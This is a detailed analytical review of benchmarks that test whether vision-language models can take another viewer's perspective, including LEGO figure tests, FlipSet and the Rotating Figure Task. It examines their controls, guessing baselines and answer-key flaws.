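The constant baseline matters most for the last question. The figure always faces either toward the object or away from it, so the answer key always contains "front" or "back", each for half the photographs. "Left" and "right" appear only alongside one of these, as in "front, left". Always answering "front" scores 50%, and of the nine models, only GPT-4o did better. Guessing at random between "left" and "right" scores about 14%.

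The smallest model, Qwen3-2B, scored 20.1%, clearly below the 32% expected from random guessing. Góral and colleagues report that models often said an object behind the figure was to its left or right. The models may have been giving the object's position in the image, which would be an egocentric error, but a model biased toward answering "left" or "right" would get a similar score.

In one example, GPT-4 Turbo answered that a dog was west of the figure, that the figure faced east, that it appeared to face the dog, and that the dog was on its left. These answers cannot all be true, because anything west of a figure that faces east is behind it. With north at the top, west is the left side of the image, so the answer that the dog was on the figure's left fits the camera's view.

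### Why counting objects is the wrong control

Góral and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between recognising objects and taking a perspective. GPT-4o's scores fit this, since it counted the objects correctly in every photograph but located them correctly from the figure's view only 59.0% of the time. But a perfect count rules out only one cause of the later errors, a failure to notice the object.

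The count is also a weak test of seeing. Every photograph contains one object and one figure on the same surface, so a model that always answered "one", "one" and "yes" would get full marks on the first three questions without using the image.

*Seeing Through Their Eyes* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2024) used a similar control in an earlier test of 12 models. The test had 230 items, each a photograph with a question. Some photographs showed LEGO figures, and others showed a man looking at coloured shapes on walls. The perspective questions were, for example, whether a figure could see the cat or how many red dots the man could see. The matching control questions were whether the cat was in the picture and how many red dots there were in total. The models averaged 83% on the controls and about 54% on the perspective questions, where guessing would score 50%.

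The correlation between the two scores across models was only 0.10, but with just 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. Even a correlation of zero would show only that finding the cat is not what limits the models, not that perspective taking is separate from seeing.

Some of the other results suggest that models may answer for the wrong figure. GPT-4o scored 71% when a picture had one figure, one object and a wardrobe that might block the view, but 37% when there was a second figure. The 12 models together fell from 53% to 39%. A model that answers for the wrong figure could score below chance, and the control question of whether the cat is present would not reveal the mistake.

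For the 144 newer photographs, the critical fact is which way the figure faces. Models were much worse at identifying this than at anything earlier in the list. Four of the nine scored below the 42% a model would get by always answering "south". All nine gave the object's compass direction correctly at least 79% of the time, so trouble with compass words alone doesn't explain the low scores.

When there is only one object and nothing blocks the view, the figure sees the object whenever it faces that way. A model that cannot tell which way the figure faces therefore has to guess whether the figure sees the object, however well the model understands seeing. Six of the nine models scored near chance on that question. A good control would ask which way the figure faces, the same cue that Prunty and colleagues marked by adding an arrow to their pictures. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) introduces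 a benchmark for orientation alone, with questions that range from whether a car faces the camera to its exact angle.

### Favourite directions and failed fixes

Several models had a favourite compass direction. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always said that the figure faced west, Llama 3.2 favoured south, and GPT-4 Turbo answered only "east" or "south". Góral and colleagues tried to break GPT-4 Turbo's habit by changing the pictures, mostly with a set of 36:

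- They removed the object. The model still answered "east" 31 times.
- They zoomed in by 10%, 30% and 50%. Accuracy stayed between 42% and 47%, and "east" remained the main answer.
- They wrote N, E, S and W on the picture. The model answered "east" 27 times, and accuracy was 34.3%.
- They replaced the toy with a real person in eight photographs. The model answered "east" for all eight.

The zoom test makes it unlikely that the figure was too small, and the photographs of a person show that the problem was not confined to toys. Góral and colleagues suggest that the model relied on habits of language instead of the picture. But a model whose image encoder did not register the figure's orientation would also have to fall back on a default answer. The failed fixes therefore do not distinguish a perception failure from a reasoning failure, and they were tried on only one model, from April 2024.

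In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated pictures, or objects within them, and trained linear probes to recover the angle from the encoders of four open models. The probes' average error was less than three degrees, although the models themselves answered badly. This is a readout failure, because the encoders captured the angle but the models didn't use it correctly. The rotation was in the plane of the image, like turning a photograph on a table, whereas telling whether a standing figure faces the camera or a dog beside it requires judging depth. The researchers also trained and tested the probes on different angles of the same few scenes.

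### Telling the model which way the figure faces

Góral and colleagues tested whether orientation was the only difficulty by adding the compass direction the figure was facing to the question about whether it sees the object. The model then only had to find the object's direction and check whether the two matched. Models gave the object's direction correctly between 80% and 99% of the time, so their scores should have risen to about that level if orientation were the only difficulty, but they improved only marginally.

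Gemini's separate answers point the same way. Suppose it works out whether the figure sees the object from the object's direction and the figure's orientation. It read the orientation correctly 64.6% of the time. When it misreads the orientation, it can still be right by luck. If the figure really faces away from the object, two of the three wrong directions also lead to the answer "no". If the figure faces the object, none of the wrong directions leads to "yes". So about a third of the misread cases should come out right, and the expected score is

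64.6% + 35.4% / 3 ≈ 76%

Gemini scored 59.0%, so it probably failed to use some of what it could report. The estimate assumes that its wrong answers about direction were evenly spread. If misreadings never led to right answers, the expected score would be about 65%, and Gemini's lower score could be due to chance.

For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 82%, and it scored 87.5%. It may sometimes have seen that the figure faced the object without being able to name the compass direction. Yet on at least 28% of the photographs, it correctly said whether the figure saw the object but lost marks on where the object was from the figure's view. Even if about an eighth of its answers about seeing were right by luck, a misread orientation is a poor explanation for the lost marks on roughly 16% of the photographs.

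The hint helps only if a model can connect a word such as "north" with a direction in the picture, and GPT-4 Turbo did badly even when the compass points were written on the picture. A plainer hint, that the figure faces away from the dog, would reveal the answer. *SPHERE* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in other spatial tasks, where models sometimes failed to connect a correct intermediate answer with the final question.

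Other ways of supplying orientation have worked better. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives models an explicit frame of reference centred on the relevant person or object, and performance improved most on tasks that depend on orientation. But the frame also does part of the perspective taking for the model, so these gains do not show that the model lacked only orientation information.

Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, reused some of the LEGO photographs for at most 40 questions about left and right. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, answered 100% of the questions correctly when the figure's view matched the camera's, but only 27% when it did not. After they trained the model to write down each object's position and orientation before answering, its accuracy on the mismatched views rose to about 87%. The training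 did not change the image encoder, so the encoder must already have captured much of the needed information. The training taught the model both to read out orientation and to reason with it, and the result does not show how much each contributed.

A model can fail to use a fact it has even in tasks without any other viewer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* describes a model trained to count the blocks of each colour in a 3D object. For objects where all its counts were right, the model named the most common colours correctly 40.8% of the time from the pictures, but 99.4% of the time when it received its own counts as text.

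### Newer models and other pictures

Most of the models in the toy-figure test are from 2024, and the newest, the small Qwen3 models, are from 2025. Results on similar tests suggest that models newer than GPT-4o still have the problem. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 was the best model overall on a group of spatial benchmarks, but perspective taking remained one of the areas where models trailed people, often by more than 30 points.

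*SpinBench* uses a stepwise design like that of the toy figures, starting with single objects and ending with perspective taking. According to *4MT-VLM* (2026), the 43 models tested on *SpinBench* had a strong egocentric bias, while people scored 91%. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) notes that many of the same models were poor at judging rotation, an easier step on which perspective taking depends. In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model trained to estimate orientation still did worse on single views of an object than systems built only for that task.

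*OrientSAM* (Fan, Yin and Li, 2026) separates questions where the camera's view and the other viewer's view give the same answer from those where the answers conflict. Eight models, including GPT-4o and two Qwen3-VL models, averaged 64% when the answers agreed and 40% when they conflicted. In the conflicts, they gave the camera's answer 60% of the time. Fan and colleagues call this a strong shortcut and attribute it to the lack of an explicit representation of orientation. But a model that gave the camera's answer on a fifth of the questions and guessed between two options on the rest would score 60% and 40%, so the averages fit a fairly weak preference for the camera's view combined with a lot of guessing.

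The benchmark that Fan and colleagues used also includes questions from the camera's viewpoint. According to *ViewSpatial-Bench* (2025), models averaged 33.2% on those and 35.7% on questions from a person's viewpoint. If the main difficulty were taking a viewpoint other than the camera's, models should have scored higher on the camera questions.

### When the model objects that a toy cannot see

Claude 3 Sonnet correctly answered 56 of the 144 questions (38.9%) about whether the figure saw the object. Random guessing would produce a score this low only about 0.5% of the time. This would look like a failure of perspective taking under the below-chance argument.

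In 39 cases, however, the model responded with an objection, for example that an inanimate LEGO toy "does not possess actual vision", even though the question had asked it to assume that the figure could see. If the researchers marked all 39 objections wrong, the model answered 56 of the other 105 questions correctly, or 53%, which is about what guessing would produce. In that case, the low score is not evidence of an egocentric bias.

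The score also depends on how the coders treated the objections. If they had counted "a toy cannot see" as "no", about half of those answers would probably have been correct, and the overall score would have been around 52%.

The question format also seems to matter. In *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, the same model had to choose between "yes" and "no" and gave an unusable answer only 0.5% of the time, although most of those questions about LEGO figures also required it to assume that a toy could see. The comparison is rough because the pictures and wording differed. A forced choice can also hide an objection, because a model inclined to object may pick "no". Testers can see such an objection if the model answers in its own words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely objected, and it scored 56.2%.

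### Depth as a control question

Judging which of two objects is closer requires more than recognising them. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared this judgement with perspective taking. They inserted a green arrow and a red ball into computer reconstructions of real scenes. For each of 94 test images, they asked both whether the arrow or the ball was closer to the observer and whether a human looking from the arrow's position, in the direction it pointed, could see the ball. Asking about a human avoids the objection that a toy cannot see.

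GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52% on the perspective question and Claude 3 Opus 50%, although each had received 20 example images with the right answers. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 87%. Step-by-step prompts did not help the models.

Only three of the 327 models in the study were vision-language models. Linsley and colleagues tested nearly all the others, mostly image-recognition networks, by training linear probes on their output. Fifteen of the networks came within the range of human accuracy on depth and three exceeded it, but the best score on the perspective question was 53.8%. Linsley and colleagues concluded that networks learn basic 3D properties from still images but don't learn how to use them to take a perspective.

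Depth is a better control than counting, because it requires some information about the scene's layout. But a network can encode that the arrow is closer than the ball without encoding which way the arrow points or whether a suitcase blocks the line between them. People scored only 75% on depth, lower than on perspective, so they evidently did not need the exact depth order to judge what was visible from the arrow. The probes' failure is also weak evidence that the networks lacked the information, because judging a line of sight means combining two positions, a direction and any obstacles, which a linear probe may be unable to do.

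Linsley and colleagues then trained the networks on the perspective question, and four reached human accuracy. In a further test, the researchers moved the arrow and ball step by step past an object that blocked the view for part of the way. Three people averaged 87%, but the best network scored 66%. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answers showed that the networks had located the arrow and the ball. The networks had apparently learned to judge from the size and position of the two objects rather than follow the arrow's line of sight, a shortcut that worked on the first set of pictures.

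## FlipSet: 103 models asked what a monkey sees on a card

The toy figures faced different ways, and models often went wrong because they could not tell which way. FlipSet, introduced in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, removes that variation by always placing a plush monkey directly opposite the camera. A card with letters or digits stands between them, and the model has to say what the monkey sees on it. The 103 models averaged 8.96%, where guessing would give 25%, and mostly chose the string as it appears from the camera. The researchers conclude that models can recognize that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, and can rotate a string to some extent, but cannot combine the two abilities.

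### The card and the four answers

The card is a white A4 sheet with black characters in the middle, standing upright on a wooden floor. The camera faces its front and the monkey faces its back. The researchers chose flat strings because earlier tests with three-dimensional scenes also required models to judge depth and keep track of hidden objects. They wrote the answer key by turning each string 180 degrees in the plane of the card, so 81 becomes 18 and "nod" becomes "pou".

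Each question has four options, meant to show how a model went wrong. The paper prints the options for three cards.

| Card | Right answer in the key | Own view | Look-alike | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 81 | 78 | 87 |
| q | b | q | p | d |
| nod | pou | nod | uop | don |

FlipSet uses 28 strings, from single letters to mixtures such as W819. Each appears with its answer options in 12 orders, which makes 336 questions per model. Empty or unusable replies go into a fifth category.

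### What the models chose

Ninety-four of the 103 models (91.3%) scored below 25%. The median was 5.36%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 33.9%.

The paper describes 75.88% as the own-view share of errors in one place and of all answers in another. The abstract in the conference proceedings also gives it as "three-quarters of errors". The five categories add up to 100% only if 75.88% is a share of all answers. Own-view answers then make up 75.88/91.04, or about 83%, of errors, so the bias is somewhat stronger than the abstract suggests.

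The last column of the next table applies the earlier formula for a model that gives the own-view answer on a share s of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. The researchers did not calculate this column. An average score of 8.96% implies s = 1 − 4 × 0.0896, or about 0.64. Such a model would give the own-view answer on 64% of the questions by default and on another 9% by guessing.

| Answer | Observed | Predicted by the mixture |
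|---|---|---|
| Own view | 75.88% | 73.1% |
| Right | 8.96% | 9.0% |
| Look-alike | 8.29% | 9.0% |
| Unrelated | 5.30% | 9.0% |
| Unusable | 1.57% | 0% |

A model that only repeats the card or guesses should pick the right answer and the look-alike equally often. The observed shares fit this fairly well, differing by less than one percentage point, so the pooled answers contain almost no sign that models worked out the rotated string.

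However, the models differ greatly from one another, which the average does not show. If models guessed evenly, answers that are neither right nor own-view would be about twice as common as right answers. The paper's averages for each model family can be compared with this ratio.

| Family (number of models) | Right | Own view | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM (5) | 1.4% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
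| Llama (15) | 4.8% | 88.4% | 6.8% |
| LLaVA (12) | 9.3% | 72.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemma (4) | 13.2% | 75.5% | 11.3% |
| VisualGLM (1) | 6.0% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| XVERSE (1) | 22.9% | 24.2% | 52.9% |

The LLaVA models match the mixture almost exactly, and XVERSE seems to have guessed nearly every time. The Gemma models were right more often than their other answers would predict. If they guessed evenly, luck accounts for fewer than six of their 13.2 points, so they probably rotated some of the strings. VisualGLM fits no version of the mixture, because its remaining answers were about ten times as common as its right ones, and even guessing would make them only twice as common.

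### Models that always answered A

The researchers say that each type of answer appears equally often in positions A, B, C and D, but their list of the 12 orders shows that this holds only for the right answer and the look-alike. The own-view string is in position A in six orders and never in D, and the unrelated string is in D in six orders and never in A.

A model that answered "A" to everything would therefore be right 25% of the time, give the own-view answer 50% of the time and pick the look-alike 25% of the time. Falcon and OmniLMM match the first two figures exactly. OpenFlamingo was right 25.6% of the time and gave the own-view answer 17.6% of the time, which is within a few answers of the results of always choosing C. At least two and probably three of the nine models that did not fall below chance may have ignored the picture.

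Other models show smaller signs of the same habit. The researchers note that look-alike answers were especially common in the seventh, eighth and ninth orders, which are the three with the look-alike in position A. They consider the effect of position limited, and for most models it must be, because no preference for a letter can produce own-view answers more than half the time. The effect may still help explain why the models chose the unrelated string less often than the mixture predicts.

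### Did the models read the cards?

The researchers take the low share of look-alike answers, 8.29%, as evidence that poor recognition was not the problem. This assumes that a model that misreads a card will choose the look-alike, which is doubtful for the printed examples. A model turning the 81 card would reach the look-alike, 78, only if it read the card as something like 8L. If it misread 81 as 31 and turned it correctly, it would find no matching option.

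The look-alikes for the other two cards reflect mistakes in turning the text more than mistakes in reading it. A model gets "uop" from "nod" by turning each letter but keeping the letters in their original order. It gets "don", the supposedly unrelated option, by reversing the order without turning the letters. So a low rate of look-alike answers is weak evidence that models recognised the characters.

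The own-view answers are better evidence, since a model that couldn't read a card would be unlikely to keep choosing the string printed on it, apart from the preference for A and for familiar words such as "nod". But FlipSet has no control question asking what the card says.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did ask that question in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, using similar material. They showed nine small open models 342 pictures of strings made from characters that turn into one another when rotated, such as b and q or 6 and 9. Seven of the models read at least 89% of the strings correctly. The other two, Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, read 24% and 13%. Most of FlipSet's models could therefore probably read its large, plain characters, but some older or smaller ones may not have been able to.

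### What a monkey behind the card would see

The answer key has a more serious problem. The monkey sits behind an upright card with print on the front. If the card is opaque and has nothing on the back, the monkey sees a blank surface, which is not one of the answer options.

If the card were transparent, the monkey would see the string in mirror writing. For a viewer behind an upright card, left and right swap but top and bottom do not, so a point x to the right of the card's centre and y above it appears at (−x, y). If the card lies flat on a table, a viewer on the far side sees both directions reversed, and the point appears at (−x, −y), which is a half-turn. The answer key uses a half-turn, although the card is standing up.

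| Card | Half-turn (the key) | Seen from behind through the card |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18, with the 1 reversed |
| 89 | 68 | 98, with the 9 reversed |
| 168 | 891 | 861, with the 6 and 1 reversed |
| d | p | b |
| dd | pp | bb |
| do | op | ob |
| nod | pou | bon, with the n reversed |
| pond | puod | bnoq, with the n reversed |
| W819 | 618M | 918W, with the 9 and 1 reversed |

These are the paper's examples for its nine categories of string. Only 81 gives the same reading both ways, because an 8 looks the same in a mirror and a reversed 1 is still readable as a 1. Its category has two of the 28 items. The examples for the other eight categories all give a different reading each way. The researchers call the change from "nod" to "pou" "letter mirroring", but a mirror would turn the d into a b, and the p in "pou" comes from a half-turn.

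At least one model was marked wrong for an answer that would be right if the card were transparent. Shown a q, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat wrote that it would look like a p from the opposite side, which is how a q looks from behind. The answer key has b, so the researchers classified the answer as a look-alike error and cited it as an example of confusing similar contours. One correct answer does not show that the model worked out the geometry, but the test could not give it credit if it had.

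An own-view answer can also be defensible. Another model, deepseek-vl2, noted that the monkey was behind the card but wrote that "the number doesn't change", which would be true if the card had the same number on both sides, as many signs do. A model might also think the question is asking which string is on the card.

FlipSet builds on an experiment without this problem. Zhao, Malle and Gweon (2016), in *Is it a nine, or a six?*, showed four-year-olds a photograph of a puppet called Emma looking at a numeral lying flat on a table. The child saw a 9 and Emma saw a 6. Because the numeral lay flat, a half-turn gives her view correctly. In two experiments, 62% to 70% of the children correctly said what the number looked like from Emma's side. About as many (61% to 75%) were correct about their own side, so egocentrism alone cannot explain their mistakes.

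Zhao and colleagues mainly studied whose view children choose when nobody tells them. Emma asked, "What's the number on the table?" 70% of the children answered from her side when she had said that she knew nothing about numbers and wanted to learn, compared with 25% when she had said that she knew all about numbers and wanted to teach. The researchers point out that neither answer to her question is simply wrong. FlipSet avoids this ambiguity by asking what the monkey sees, but standing the card up introduced another ambiguity.

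It is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from the answer key. A model that took the card to be transparent would find its exact answer among the options for only some cards. For "nod", all four options would be wrong by its reading, and it might well choose the printed string. On the other hand, a model that pictured mirror writing should have done well with 81, but the paper does not report scores for each string. Models also make egocentric errors when the key is sound, as GPT-4o-mini did with the symbols that Prunty and colleagues put on the floor. So at least some models do have the bias, but FlipSet's score of 8.96% may exaggerate it.

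### Three control scores

The researchers gave 24 of the models two further tasks with the same pictures. In one, the model had to say whether the monkey sees something different from what the camera shows. The researchers call this "theory of mind", by which they mean only a basic awareness that views differ. In the other, the model had to give the string after a rotation, with no mention of the monkey's view.

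| | Knows that views differ | Rotation alone | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 models | 90.4% | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 100% | 51.4% | 31.0% |

The first score shows very little, because the question takes a yes or no answer and "yes" is right for every string. A model that always answers "yes" will score 100% without using the picture. The researchers could have included strings that stay the same after a half-turn, such as 69 or "pod", for which the right answer by their own key is "no". They could also have created "no" items by putting the monkey next to the camera in some pictures.

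The second score is almost exactly chance level. If a model can rotate a share a of the strings and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its score r will be a + (1 − a)/4. Solving for a gives

a = (r − 0.25) / 0.75

For an average score of 26.1%, a is about 1.5%. The models as a group therefore showed hardly any ability to rotate strings, even when the task didn't involve a monkey.

### Is there a "compositional deficit"?

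The researchers' main claim is that models have the two component abilities but fail to combine them, which they call a compositional deficit. They reason that if a model could combine them, its score on the full task would be about the product of its two control scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on recognizing that views differ and 50.5% on rotation, so it should score 50.5% on the full task, but it scored 33.9%. Twenty-two of the 24 models fell short of their product, with a median shortfall of 52.3%.

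But the product counts lucky guesses as ability. A model that always says the views differ but cannot rotate anything would score 25% on the rotation questions by guessing. On the full task, it would choose the string it can see on the card and score 0%. The product predicts 25%, so the model would have a shortfall of 100%, even though it has only one of the two abilities and therefore nothing to combine.

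Corrected for guessing, Qwen's rotation score implies that it can rotate (0.505 − 0.25)/0.75 = 34.0% of the strings. If it rotated the same share on the full task and gave the own-view answer for the rest, it would score 34.0%. It scored 33.9%, so its failures at rotation account for its whole deficit on the full task.

For InternVL2.5-38B, which scored 31.0%, the same calculation predicts 35.2%. If the rotation control also had 336 questions and the answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4.4 points, so the gap could easily be luck. It would be even less informative if the models tended to answer the same card the same way each time.

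The two models may still combine the abilities imperfectly, because the correction for guessing assumes that they guessed evenly among the options when they could not rotate a string. If Qwen instead repeated the printed string whenever rotation failed, few of its right answers were lucky guesses. It could then rotate about half of the strings, and the drop to 33.9% would be real. The researchers report how often models chose each option on the full task but not on the rotation control, so their figures fit either explanation.

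Answers on the rotation control may well have been uneven. Of the 24 models, 13 scored below 25% on it, and the LLaVA-OneVision models averaged 21.8%. The formula gives such models a negative ability, which makes no sense and suggests that some of them also chose one wrong option disproportionately on this control. The paper's text reports 16 models that scored above chance on rotation but not on the full task, while its chart shows only 11 in total above chance on rotation.

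A genuine drop could also occur because the rotation question specifies the operation, whereas the model must infer from the question about the monkey that a half-turn is wanted. For an upright card, a half-turn is the wrong operation. A model that can rotate strings and recognize that the monkey's view differs could therefore fail the full task by inferring a different view from the one the designers intended.

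Across the 24 models, scores on rotation and on the full task rise together (r = 0.746), which the researchers take to confirm that the full task requires mental rotation. A general tendency to repeat the printed string could also produce this correlation, because it would lower both scores. Scores on knowing that views differ were uncorrelated with scores on the full task (r = 0.010). With only 24 models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4, and a question whose answer is always "yes" could not be expected to predict much.

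A better test of the claim would take only the strings that a model rotates correctly in all 12 orders, which rules out most lucky guesses, and measure how often the model is right about the monkey's view of those strings. If Qwen reliably turned "nod" into "pou" but said that the monkey sees "nod", it would have failed to use an ability it has. This would count as an error only if the card lay flat.

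### The same failure without a monkey

Wang and colleagues tested rotation alone, without answer options, which removes most of the benefit of guessing. After the nine models had read the strings, they were asked what each string would be if the picture were turned 180 degrees. The best model was right 6.14% of the time and the worst 0.29%. The corrected average on FlipSet's control, 1.5%, is in the same range.

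They also tried rewording the question. One version told models not to copy the visible string, and another explained that the order of the characters is reversed and each character turns upside down. No model scored above 6% with any wording except the original. The wrong answers they print show that models often made only one of the two changes. For a picture of "6b", which becomes "q9", several answered "b6", reversing the order without turning the characters.

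The result hardly changed when the researchers replaced the pictures with typed text. Six of the models accepted questions without an image, and four of these repeated the typed strings perfectly. None gave the rotated form more than 3.22% of the time. Reading typed text requires no vision, and the task involved no other viewer, so neither perception nor a poor grasp of other minds can be the main reason these models failed. They cannot reliably perform the rotation that FlipSet's answers depend on.

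A low FlipSet score is a reasoning failure in one sense, since a model can read the card and still give the wrong answer. But the reasoning is about how letters look upside down. A person who understood that the monkey has a different view but was bad at picturing inverted letters could fail in the same way, and their score would be weak evidence about their theory of mind.

Models also fall back on the printed string when there is no monkey. Wang and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, more closely and estimated from each layer which string it would output. In the late layers, the estimate moved towards the original string and away from the rotated one. The apparent egocentric bias may therefore partly be a tendency to repeat visible text when a model cannot transform it.

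The same study found that the model's internal activations when it tried to predict the rotated string resembled those when it read a picture that had actually been rotated. The study suggests that the model had some information about the rotated string but did not use it in its answer. This would resemble a readout failure, except that the information would come from the model's own processing rather than the picture. The evidence is weak because the best-matching comparison shared both the picture format and the wording about rotation with the prediction task. A comparison using the unrotated picture and the same wording would be needed to tell whether the resemblance has anything to do with the string.

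FlipSet also says that step-by-step reasoning often strengthens the bias, but it supports this with sample answers from three models and doesn't give scores with and without such reasoning. One of the samples suggests difficulty in carrying out the transformation. OpenFlamingo-9B said that it needed to reverse and rotate the characters, which was the correct plan for finding the monkey's view. It turned the n into a u and the d into a p, but left the characters in their original order and answered "uop".

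### People and newer models

FlipSet has no human scores. The nearest comparison is *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), in which nine people judged whether one picture of a character was a rotated version of another. They were right on every pair, including those in Armenian and Malayalam script, and took less than three seconds on average. But they only had to compare two pictures they could see, with rotations of at most 90 degrees. Predicting what "pond" looks like upside down is harder. Testing adults on FlipSet's own questions would provide human scores and show whether people agree with its answer key. Some would probably be confused about how the monkey can see the front of the card.

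The scores are also a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. FlipSet's models have between 1 and 90 billion parameters, and the families named in the paper do not include GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, from October 2026, cites FlipSet but tests GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models on different pictures. Some newer models still have trouble with rotation. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), accuracy on questions about a quarter-turn ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for Claude, and the ranking was similar for half-turns. Those questions come from a different benchmark, so the scores cannot be converted into FlipSet scores.

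Rerunning FlipSet on current models would be cheap, but a better model might score lower with the present pictures. If it correctly identified that the monkey faces the back of the card, it could answer that the monkey sees nothing, which would be scored as unusable. Laying the card flat between the camera and the monkey would make the existing answer key correct for all 28 strings. The researchers could then add some strings that read the same from both sides and a question about what is written on the card.

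## Rotated figures and object grids, shown as pictures and as text

FlipSet used only opposite views, but Prunty and colleagues rotated the person in their pictures through every angle, which exposes a model that turns every symbol upside down. They also gave models a puzzle about hidden objects both as a picture and as text, to test how much the pictures contributed to the errors.

They tested four OpenAI models: 2024 versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and the reasoning models o4-mini and o3, from April 2025. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, and the results may not hold for them.

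### The Rotating Figure Task and its controls

Each picture shows the model a person standing in the middle of a room, seen from above. On the floor is a symbol that reads as a different one upside down, such as a 6 or a p. The person's view has the same orientation as the image when they face the top of it (0°) and the opposite orientation when they face the bottom (180°). The researchers used a program to generate 15,000 pictures and asked 27,000 questions about them.

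For Level 1, the model had to determine whether the person could see the symbol, or whether the symbol was in front of or behind the person. For Level 2, it had to determine which number or letter the person saw, or whether the symbol was on the person's left or right. The hardest pictures had two symbols, and the model had to name the one on a given side from the person's viewpoint.

In one control, the models had to name a symbol as it appeared in the image or say which side of the image it was on. In the other, they had to say which wall the person was facing, giving either its colour or its side of the image. They often named the wrong wall, even when an added arrow showed the person's line of sight.

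| Model | Names an upright symbol | Names the colour of the wall ahead | Same, leaving out corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 59% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 70% | 77% |
| o3 | 82% | 72% | 80% |

Guessing would score 25% on the walls. The last column leaves out pictures in which the person faces within 10 degrees of a corner, where two walls are about equally good answers. Models scored somewhat higher, between 68% and 84% after the same exclusion, when they could name the side of the image instead of the colour. Prunty and colleagues call performance on the perceptual controls strong, which is fair for the symbols but not for the direction the person faces.

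The symbol control is also incomplete because it used only upright symbols, whereas in the perspective questions the symbol turns with the person and often lies on its side in the image.

### Accuracy by angle

The table gives the Level 2 scores for pictures with one symbol. Each percentage in the four angle columns rests on about 750 trials.

| Question and model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° | 0–45° plus 135–180° |
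|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which symbol: GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% | 89% |
| Which symbol: GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% | 85% |
| Which symbol: o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% | 102% |
| Which symbol: o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% | 132% |
| Left or right: GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% | 97% |
| Left or right: GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% | 97% |
| Left or right: o4-mini | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% | 166% |
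| Left or right: o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% | 127% |

Averaged over all angles, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini both named the right symbol about 40% of the time, but they did well at different angles. GPT-4o-mini was right mostly when the views matched, as it would be if it simply read the symbol off the image. o4-mini did best at both ends of the range of angles and worst in the middle. The reasoning models did well at the ends only compared with the middle, and even o3 named the wrong symbol in 40% of the pictures where the views nearly matched.

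The sums in the last column, which Prunty and colleagues do not report, give a rough test of whether a model takes the person's direction into account. Suppose a model ignores the person, reads the symbol as it lies in the image on some trials and turns it upside down on the rest. The first reading is right when the views match and the second when they are opposite, so the two scores can add up to at most 100%. The same limit applies to keeping or swapping left and right. A total clearly above 100% means that the model's answers depended on which way the person faced, or on something that varied with it, such as where in the room the symbol lay.

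The totals for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are below 100% on both questions, so these scores give no evidence that either model used the person's direction. The total for o3 is well above 100% on both. The total for o4-mini is far above 100% for left and right but barely above it for symbols, so the model could use the person's direction to tell left from right but mostly failed to use it for symbols.

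GPT-4o's score of 31% at matching views is odd, because the model only had to read a slightly tilted symbol. It could evidently do that, since it scored 75% at matching views in the supposedly harder pictures with two symbols. It probably turned the single symbol upside down unnecessarily. The instructions may have encouraged this by reminding models that a number can look like a 6 or a 9 depending on the angle.

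With two symbols, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 75% when the views matched and 2% when they were opposite. The reasoning models fell from nearly 80% to about 30%. Random guessing would score 25%, because there are two symbols and each can be read either way up.

On the Level 1 question, whether the person could see the symbol, o3 scored between 75% and 79% at every angle. Because its accuracy barely varied with the angle, its errors are unlikely to come from difficulty in taking the person's perspective. Some may come from unusable replies, which made up 11% of o3's answers even when it was asked which side of the image the symbol was on.

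GPT-4o-mini scored 40% on the same question when the views matched, below the 50% expected from guessing. This was not an egocentric error, because the symbol is always visible in the picture, so a model answering from its own view would always say "can see" and score 50%. GPT-4o-mini might have answered as if every person faced the bottom of the picture, which would also explain its 74% score when they did. But it scored 57% when asked whether the symbol was in front of or behind the person, although the two questions have equivalent answers in every picture. Its low score therefore depended partly on the question's wording.

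### What a "swap left and right" rule predicts

Prunty and colleagues attribute the failures to "simple mirroring heuristics". For left and right, such a heuristic would keep the image's left and right if the person faces the top of the image and swap them if the person faces the bottom.

The rule of keeping or swapping the sides of the image fails when the person faces the right edge, because their left is then towards the top. The symbol always lay within 30 degrees of the line of sight, so it was in the right half of the image whether it was on the person's left or right. The rule gives the same answer in both cases and is right half the time. This holds for every angle from 45 to 135 degrees, so the rule predicts high scores at both ends of the full range of angles and 50% in between.

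The scores of o3 roughly fit this, with 56% and 50% in the middle, though its scores at the ends are low for a model that applies the rule reliably. But o4-mini scored 66% and 63% in the middle, which is too far above 50% to be luck with 750 trials each. At least some of the time, it must have done more than keep or swap the sides of the image.

For symbols, the matching rule is to keep a 6 as it is or turn it into a 9, but this rule gives no clear answer when the 6 lies on its side.

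### The studies by Leonard and colleagues

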